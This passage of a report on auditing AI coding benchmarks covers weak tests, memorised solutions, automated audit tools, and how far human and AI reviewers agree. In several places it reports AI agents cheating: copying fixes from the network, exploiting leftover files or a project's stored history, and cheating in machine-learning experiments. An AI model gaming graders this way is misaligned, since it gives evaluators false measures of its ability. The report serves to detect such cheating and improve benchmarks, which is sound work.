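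OpenAI's audit does not divide the 80.3% among these causes, so nobody can correct the score with one formula. Each cause calls for a different test:

| How the agent passed | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Weak tests | Stricter tests reject the patch |
| Guessed requirement | The model can work out the detail with the repository in front of it, but not from the issue alone |
| Remembered solution | The model can state the detail from the issue alone |
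| Copied solution | The log shows the download, or the success disappears when the network is blocked |

The tests for guessing and memory follow a suggestion by Aggarwal and Hu. They also propose comparing models released at different times, because a model that finished training before the fix existed cannot have memorised it.

### Wrong solutions among the passes

The February audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so, like CORE-Bench's rescoring, it could provide little evidence about false passes.

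In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) regraded 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, using stronger tests. They used AI models to write tests for code that the original tests never reached. They also had models invent plausible but wrong patches, and added tests that caught them. Of the 11,041 patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

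Some of those rejections are debatable. One task is to change how Django passes a password to a PostgreSQL database. The original test uses a text password, and 25 patches passed it but failed a new test with a non-text password. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong because the developers' fix converts every password to text. But their summary of the issue doesn't mention other kinds of password, so the new test may be too strict. They tried to remove tests tied to details of the reference solution, but their process relies on AI judgments and will miss some.

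Yu and colleagues found that stronger tests lowered the leading agents' scores by 14.6 percentage points on average, while Aggarwal and Hu found that looser tests could raise scores by up to 12 points. Making only one of these corrections would therefore still leave scores distorted.

Auditors can find both kinds of error by sampling tasks at random and checking passes as well as failures. In the LessWrong audit of SWE-bench Pro, overly lenient tests were among the most common problems. For example, one task from the forum software NodeBB is to let users register with an invitation and no email address. Both of its tests supply an email address, so an agent could pass without implementing the main feature.

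Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, also sampled tasks at random. It collected attempts by ten model configurations at 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and had an AI model judge the patches, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. The benchmark's tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of incorrect ones. With that rejection rate, a perfect agent would score 76%, close to the ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit, though 30 tasks is a small sample.

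Datacurve reported error rates of 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE, but *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, identified 29 of DeepSWE's 113 instructions as underspecified. The two results are compatible. In the two tasks that *TestJack* examines in detail, the official tests don't check the point that the instruction leaves open, so every audited attempt passed.

### Sound tasks with familiar answers

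A task with a clear instruction and a fair grader can still give a misleading score if the model's training data included the solution. This is called contamination. Human validation can't detect it, because working through a task doesn't reveal what a model was trained on.

Suppose an agent would solve 60% of tasks it had never seen, and has memorised the fixes for 18% of a benchmark's tasks. If it always passes the memorised ones, it will score about 67% on sound tasks (0.18 + 0.82 × 0.6).

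OpenAI tested SWE-bench Verified for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the exact code change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from a file it had not been shown. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed some of them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints and manually reviewed the examples it published. These examples show that the models had memorised some tasks, but they don't show how many.

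Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much models had memorised the tasks. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without the code, and compared its answers with the real fix. Every model they tested showed some recall on over 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases where a model named the right file or function, which it might work out from general knowledge of Django. On more than 18% of the tasks, models recalled parts of the patch or the tests, which is much harder to explain without memorisation.

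Chen and colleagues then reworded the issues, changed names such as `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`, reordered functions and rewrote some of the code, all without changing the programs' behaviour. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same edits had no effect on scores for tasks created after the models' release, although the agents needed more steps, so added difficulty alone does not explain the drop. Part of it may come from familiarity with popular projects rather than memory of particular fixes, but either would make a score a poor guide to work on private code.

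Sometimes the task itself contains the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a study of contamination, cites an earlier finding that 32.67% of successful SWE-bench patches involved solutions given in the issue or its comments. Brand and Denain don't consider this a fault, because people who report real bugs often suggest a fix. An agent that applies a suggested fix has done a realistic job, but its success doesn't support the claim that it could find the fix alone.

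Some developers now screen benchmarks for memorised tasks. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), a more recent coding benchmark, Anthropic screened SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the suspect tasks out of its main scores. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish such checks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset.

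To try to prevent contamination, SWE-bench Pro uses public projects with licences that discourage companies from training on the code, and private code bought from startups. OpenAI found fewer signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But the public fixes are older than the models that Dan and colleagues tested, and the network restrictions in those tests stop models from copying fixes but don't stop them from remembering fixes.

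The private tasks offer some protection against contamination, and scores on them were much lower. In 2025, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of the 276 private tasks, which came from startups. Contamination may explain part of that gap, but the startups' code may also be harder to work with.

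## Checking tasks with people, scripts and AI models

Human validators missed many faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and later audits relied partly on AI models to find them. Scripts, people and models detect different faults, so most benchmarks need all three.

| Checker | Finds most easily | Tends to miss | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Failed installations, dead links, a reference solution that no longer passes | Unclear instructions | Very little per rerun |
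| Person | Unfair or unrealistic requests | Assumptions shared with the task's author, small mismatches between files | Minutes to hours per task |
| AI model | Contradictions between files, patterns in failed attempts | Shortages of memory or time, some ambiguous terms | Often under a dollar per task |

Scripts can check part of a task's instructions as well as its software. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents write a whole Python library from a long specification, and the grader runs the original library's tests on the result. If the specification leaves out a function that the tests call, the task is impossible. The builders used a script to list every function and class in the original code and checked that the specification described each one. Python experts also read the specifications, since a function can be described incorrectly.

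Whether an omission is unfair often depends on what a reader can be expected to know. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 coding tasks in ten languages, with instructions that deliberately leave out local knowledge. One task is to break Czech sentences into lines following Czech typographic rules, and the instruction gives only some of the rules. This is fair if an ordinary Czech programmer would know the others or could easily find them. German sales tax rules have too many exceptions to expect the same of a German programmer, so the instruction for a task about them specifies a date and a list of products. A script cannot judge which omissions are fair, so Kim and colleagues used AI models and had people recheck the models' judgments.

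### BenchGuard: comparing every file of a task

In April 2026, Tu and colleagues released BenchGuard, a tool that gives an AI model a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment settings in a single prompt. The model checks each part against the others and lists possible faults, citing the lines that conflict. It reports two faults as one if a single correction would remove both.

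The two ScienceAgentBench faults described earlier show why this works. A reviewer can notice the wrong data file or the search for drug names only by comparing two parts of the task. All five AI models that Tu and colleagues tested found both faults when the tool was also given an agent's program.

ScienceAgentBench's creators confirmed 12 faults in total that the audit had found, although they and nine subject experts had already reviewed the 102 tasks over several rounds. This count cannot be used to work out what share of all the faults the audit found, because it leaves out any that the audit missed.

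BIXBench provides a more independent test, because experts had separately revised 17 of the 50 tasks that Tu and colleagues audited. These revisions addressed 24 distinct issues. The number that BenchGuard matched exactly depends on how many models had to report an issue:

| Rule | Issues matched |
|---|---|
| Any of the five models | 20 of 24 (83.3%) |
| At least two models | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Best single model | 13 of 24 (54.2%) |
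| At least three models | 11 of 24 (45.8%) |

The 83.3% therefore comes from pooling all five models, which also produced 383 findings for people to sort. Of these, 272 did not match any of the experts' revisions, even partly. Tu and colleagues judged 24 of the 272 to be strong evidence of further faults in five tasks. The false alarms are a minor burden, since the sorting took less than an hour and running all five models on the 50 tasks cost $14.38.

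All five models missed one issue, an ambiguous use of "frequency ratio". Giving the models evidence from an agent's attempts had mixed effects. On ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5.4 matched seven of the 12 faults without the agent's full program and ten with it. On BIXBench, where the models got only summaries of the attempts, Claude Opus 4.6's matches fell from 13 to eight.

### Auto Benchmark Audit: 168 benchmarks

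A month later, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea on a much larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, downloads a benchmark and has an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 inspect each task using a command line. The agent can work from the task's files alone or also read logs of earlier attempts.

To rate a fault, the auditing agent estimates whether most of five experienced developers, given the instruction, would produce a solution that passes. A fault is minor if they could close the gap with deliberate work, such as consulting the project's history, and major if no amount of expertise would be enough. A hard task with a clear instruction has no fault on this scale.

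The audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, using only the tasks' files. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. In coding benchmarks, it flagged major faults in 14.1% of tasks.

These are shares of flagged tasks, and some flags are wrong. People reviewed 56 major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks, fully confirmed 73%, and found 91% at least partly correct. One finding they rejected was the auditing agent's objection that a grader accepted only an unofficial source for a spreadsheet entry.

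The review is weak evidence about the other 156 benchmarks. The tool flagged nearly every task in some of them, including 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench and 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards. A single fault repeated across a benchmark could explain such figures, but so could a mistake in how the tool collected the files.

The tool also misses faults. Working from the files alone, it flagged major faults in only 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, though OpenAI's engineers had found serious faults in 82. Reading logs as well helps, raising the share of tasks with major flags by an average of 8.5 percentage points across eight benchmarks.

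#### A comparison with the maintainers' repairs

Terminal-Bench 2 is a good test of the tool because the benchmark's maintainers repaired tasks without seeing the tool's findings. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues counted 22 tasks in the maintainers' list of changes, excluded four whose repairs they considered routine maintenance, and split the repairs to the other 18 into 21 issues. With access to logs, the tool found 14 of the 21 issues exactly (66.7% recall), or 17 including partial matches (81.0%).

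In one task, the agent has to run an old version of Windows in an emulator, a program that imitates another computer, and make it accept keyboard commands. The grader sends these commands through a file called /tmp/qemu-monitor.sock, which the instruction does not mention. The tool found this fault but missed the unstated rule that a database must stay identical byte for byte, and leftover files in another task that let agents cheat.

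Of the four tasks set aside, two had run out of memory and two had broken reference solutions. The tool reported none of these problems. If each counts as one more issue, exact recall falls to 14 of 25, or 56%. Replaying the reference solution in the agent's container could have exposed all four, so a model that reads files can't replace a script that runs them.

The tool's precision was 58.3% for exact matches and 70.8% when partial matches were included. These figures are probably too low, because a finding counted as wrong if the maintainers had not repaired that fault. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 11 findings on seven tasks outside the maintainers' list and judged eight correct and one partly correct.

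### Why higher scores do not confirm the flags

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues report that removing flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. These figures appear to be in percentage points, like the paper's other score changes, and appear to reflect the removal of all flagged tasks, including those with only minor faults. The leading system's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 90.8% when all flagged tasks were removed, but only to 84.1% when those with minor faults were kept.

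A rise of this kind would occur even if the flagged tasks were sound. Suppose an agent scores s on the whole benchmark, and the flagged tasks make up a share r of it. If the agent passes a share q of the flagged tasks, its score without them is

(s − r × q) / (1 − r)

and the increase is

r × (s − q) / (1 − r)

Removing the flagged tasks raises the score whenever the agent does worse on them than on the benchmark as a whole. With s = 70%, r = 20% and q = 30%, the score rises from 70% to 80%. Removing the same number of hard but fair tasks with the same pass rate would raise it by the same amount, because the formula doesn't depend on why the agent failed.

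The auditing agent may also be biased towards flagging tasks that agents failed, because the logs include the test results. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues checked for this by comparing its flags on passed and failed tasks. On most benchmarks, audits with logs flagged about the same share of passed tasks as audits without logs, or a larger share. The flags therefore did not simply repeat the grader's verdicts, but the test results may still have influenced some of them.

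Human review is better evidence. Reviewers checked 25 major findings that the tool had made on SWE-bench Verified using logs, and fully confirmed 23. This supports removing the tasks with major faults, a change that raised scores by about five points. The case for removing tasks with only minor faults is weaker, because a skilled developer can by definition overcome a minor fault, and reviewers fully confirmed only 63% of the minor findings they checked.

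Repairing a faulty task and rerunning the agents avoids much of the problem, because an agent still has to solve the task to raise its score. Terminal-Bench did this for version 2.1, and most of the agents it reran improved. The largest gain was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. But a repair can make a task easier than its author intended, for example by adding a hint to the instruction.

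Repairing tasks can raise some scores and lower others. When ScienceAgentBench's team corrected its tasks after the BenchGuard audit, the base version of Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 6.5% to 8.2%. A specially trained version fell from 43.1% to 41.2% on another measure, which suggests that its score on the old tasks was too high.

### How far people and models agree

In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers and a separate agent-assisted review judged the same 286 flagged tasks, so human and AI reviewers can be compared. The engineers formed an opinion based on the instruction, tests and reference solution before they could see the AI analysis, which made them less likely to copy its conclusions.

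The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, compared with 200 in the agent-assisted review. They also more often chose more than one type of fault for a task. The largest difference was in tests that check too little. This was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. To notice a missing test, a reviewer has to work out what the tests should have covered, whereas a test that contradicts the instruction can be found by comparing the two.

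OpenAI also reports that in 74% of cases the engineers' judgments overlapped with the types of fault the agents had flagged. This figure measures agreement about what was wrong with a task, not about whether it was broken. OpenAI says separately that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. "Flagged" here presumably refers to the 200 tasks that the agent-assisted review had judged broken, because the engineers cleared 37 of the 286.

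On that reading, both reviews judged the same 200 tasks broken and the same 37 sound, so they agreed on 237 of 286 tasks, or 83%. But reviewers who call most tasks broken will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Here it would be about 0.51, which is only moderate agreement, and it doesn't show which review was right about the other 49 tasks.

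The engineers may also have expected to find faults, since all the tasks they saw had been flagged. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without identifying them would show how often reviewers call an apparently sound task broken.

Agreement can be much higher when the question is only whether an agent met a stated requirement, which is easier to judge than whether the requirement was fair. In *Async-RBench* (2026), which tests how agents coordinate several jobs at once, people checked the grader's decisions against the logs and outputs of sampled attempts. They agreed with the grader on 96.6% of the items, and infrastructure failures caused every disagreement.

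### Models checking tests for models

Using AI models to check tests for other AI models is circular. An auditing model may share the agents' blind spots and approve a task for the wrong reason. For example, the AI judge in the setup tool SetupX usually accepted faked packages. A model may also call an instruction unclear because models misread it, even though people would not. If builders then rewrite the instruction, the benchmark no longer measures a real weakness. AI companies have a commercial reason to welcome such changes when a benchmark ranks their own models.

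The usual safeguard is to have people make the final decision, as in OpenAI's review. Tu and colleagues recommend human approval for every repair that changes how a task is graded. Human review guards against false alarms but not against missed faults, because people normally see only what the models flagged. To estimate how many faults the models miss, people also have to review a random sample of unflagged tasks.

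Using models from different companies reduces the risk of shared errors. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automating ML for Science* when they checked whether agents had cheated in machine learning experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 usually did the auditing, and some of the agents it checked were also Claude models. The team therefore had three other agents repeat the audit on half of the attempts, and all the verdicts agreed.

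The auditors could have agreed because they all missed the same thing. Zhong and colleagues also gave them attempts from an earlier trial in which agents were known to have cheated, and auditors from all three model families caught every case. Benchmark builders could test a task auditor in the same way, by planting known faults in sound tasks and counting how many it finds. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so this test would probably overestimate the share of natural faults the auditor would catch.

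### An order of checks before release

Kim and colleagues ordered their checks from least to most expensive. Scripts ran every time an author changed a task, an AI model assessed the tasks that passed, and two rounds of human review followed. They rejected about 25% of the tasks they reviewed. *NL2Repo-Bench* added trial runs with leading agents. A senior engineer then examined every failed test to determine whether the task or the agent had caused the failure.

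A repository benchmark could combine these procedures as follows:

1. Use a script to build the environment on a clean machine and replay the reference solution several times under the agent's limits. The script should also submit an empty answer and some near misses to the grader.
2. Have AI models from at least two companies compare all the task's files, and have a person sort the findings.
3. Ask someone new to the task to complete it in the agent's container, using only what the agent will receive, and run their output through the grader.
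4. Run several different agents. Have people read the logs of failures that may be the task's fault, along with a random sample of passes.
5. After any repair, start again from the first step. If the instruction has changed, find a new person for the third.

The newcomer tries the task after scripts and models have checked it, because a person can see a task for the first time only once. If a missing package that a script would have found stops the newcomer, the builders have wasted that first attempt. Newcomers are still needed to check that the instruction is clear on its own, because a model that reads the reference solution and the tests can get the intended meaning from them.

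Builders with little money can save on the third step by using newcomers for only a sample of tasks, chosen at random so that the results apply to the rest. Skipping the second step saves little. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues put the cost of their tool at about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

### Checks after each new generation of agents

After release, a scheduled script can repeat the first step to detect changed packages or downloads. Other faults appear only when better agents attempt the tasks, as happened with CORE-Bench. Reviewers therefore have reason to check the logs again with each new generation of agents, starting with tasks that every agent fails and tasks that suddenly become easy.

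CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends using AI models to check logs for cheating because people cannot read every log and cheating may be too rare for spot checks to catch. CAISI starts with AI reviewers that flag too much, then refines their instructions after people have checked the flags. It also combines the verdicts of several models and uses disagreements between them to find unclear rules. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them better at recognising unintended ones.

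Users are another source of corrections. The AI company Z.AI published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs in version 2.1. Providing a public place to report faults takes little effort, but builders need to check the reports, since users may be more likely to complain about tasks that their own agents fail.

### What to publish

Logs are the most useful thing to publish because other people can search them for faults that the builders did not consider. SWE-bench's public logs let outsiders measure the effect of a loophole that had allowed agents to find solutions in a project's stored history. CAISI learned from other evaluators' logs that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, whereas CAISI had allowed it. The benchmark's documentation had not clearly specified either setting.

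A list of repairs should give the old text, the new text and the reason for each change. Without such a list, even the number of changed tasks can be unclear. The announcement of Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives 28 changed tasks, the Terminal-Bench dataset page gives 26, and Wang, Bianchi and colleagues counted 22 in the maintainers' description of the changes. Including the names of the changed tasks with the release would make the correct number clear.

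Builders should also publish every exclusion, including candidates rejected before release, and the stage at which each one failed. After release, anyone who removes tasks from a benchmark should name them and report the score with and without them. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues warn that people could use their flags selectively to inflate scores, so they published the evidence for each finding instead of a "cleaned" leaderboard.

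Every score needs a version number for the tasks, the grader and the scaffold, and a record of the resource limits and network settings. The version should change whenever a repair could affect a result, so that nobody compares scores on the old tasks with scores on the new ones.

A serious drawback of publishing everything is that reference solutions and detailed logs can end up in the training data of later models. CAISI suggests sharing solutions only on request or protecting them from automated collection. Builders can also publish complete records for a representative part of the benchmark and keep the rest private.
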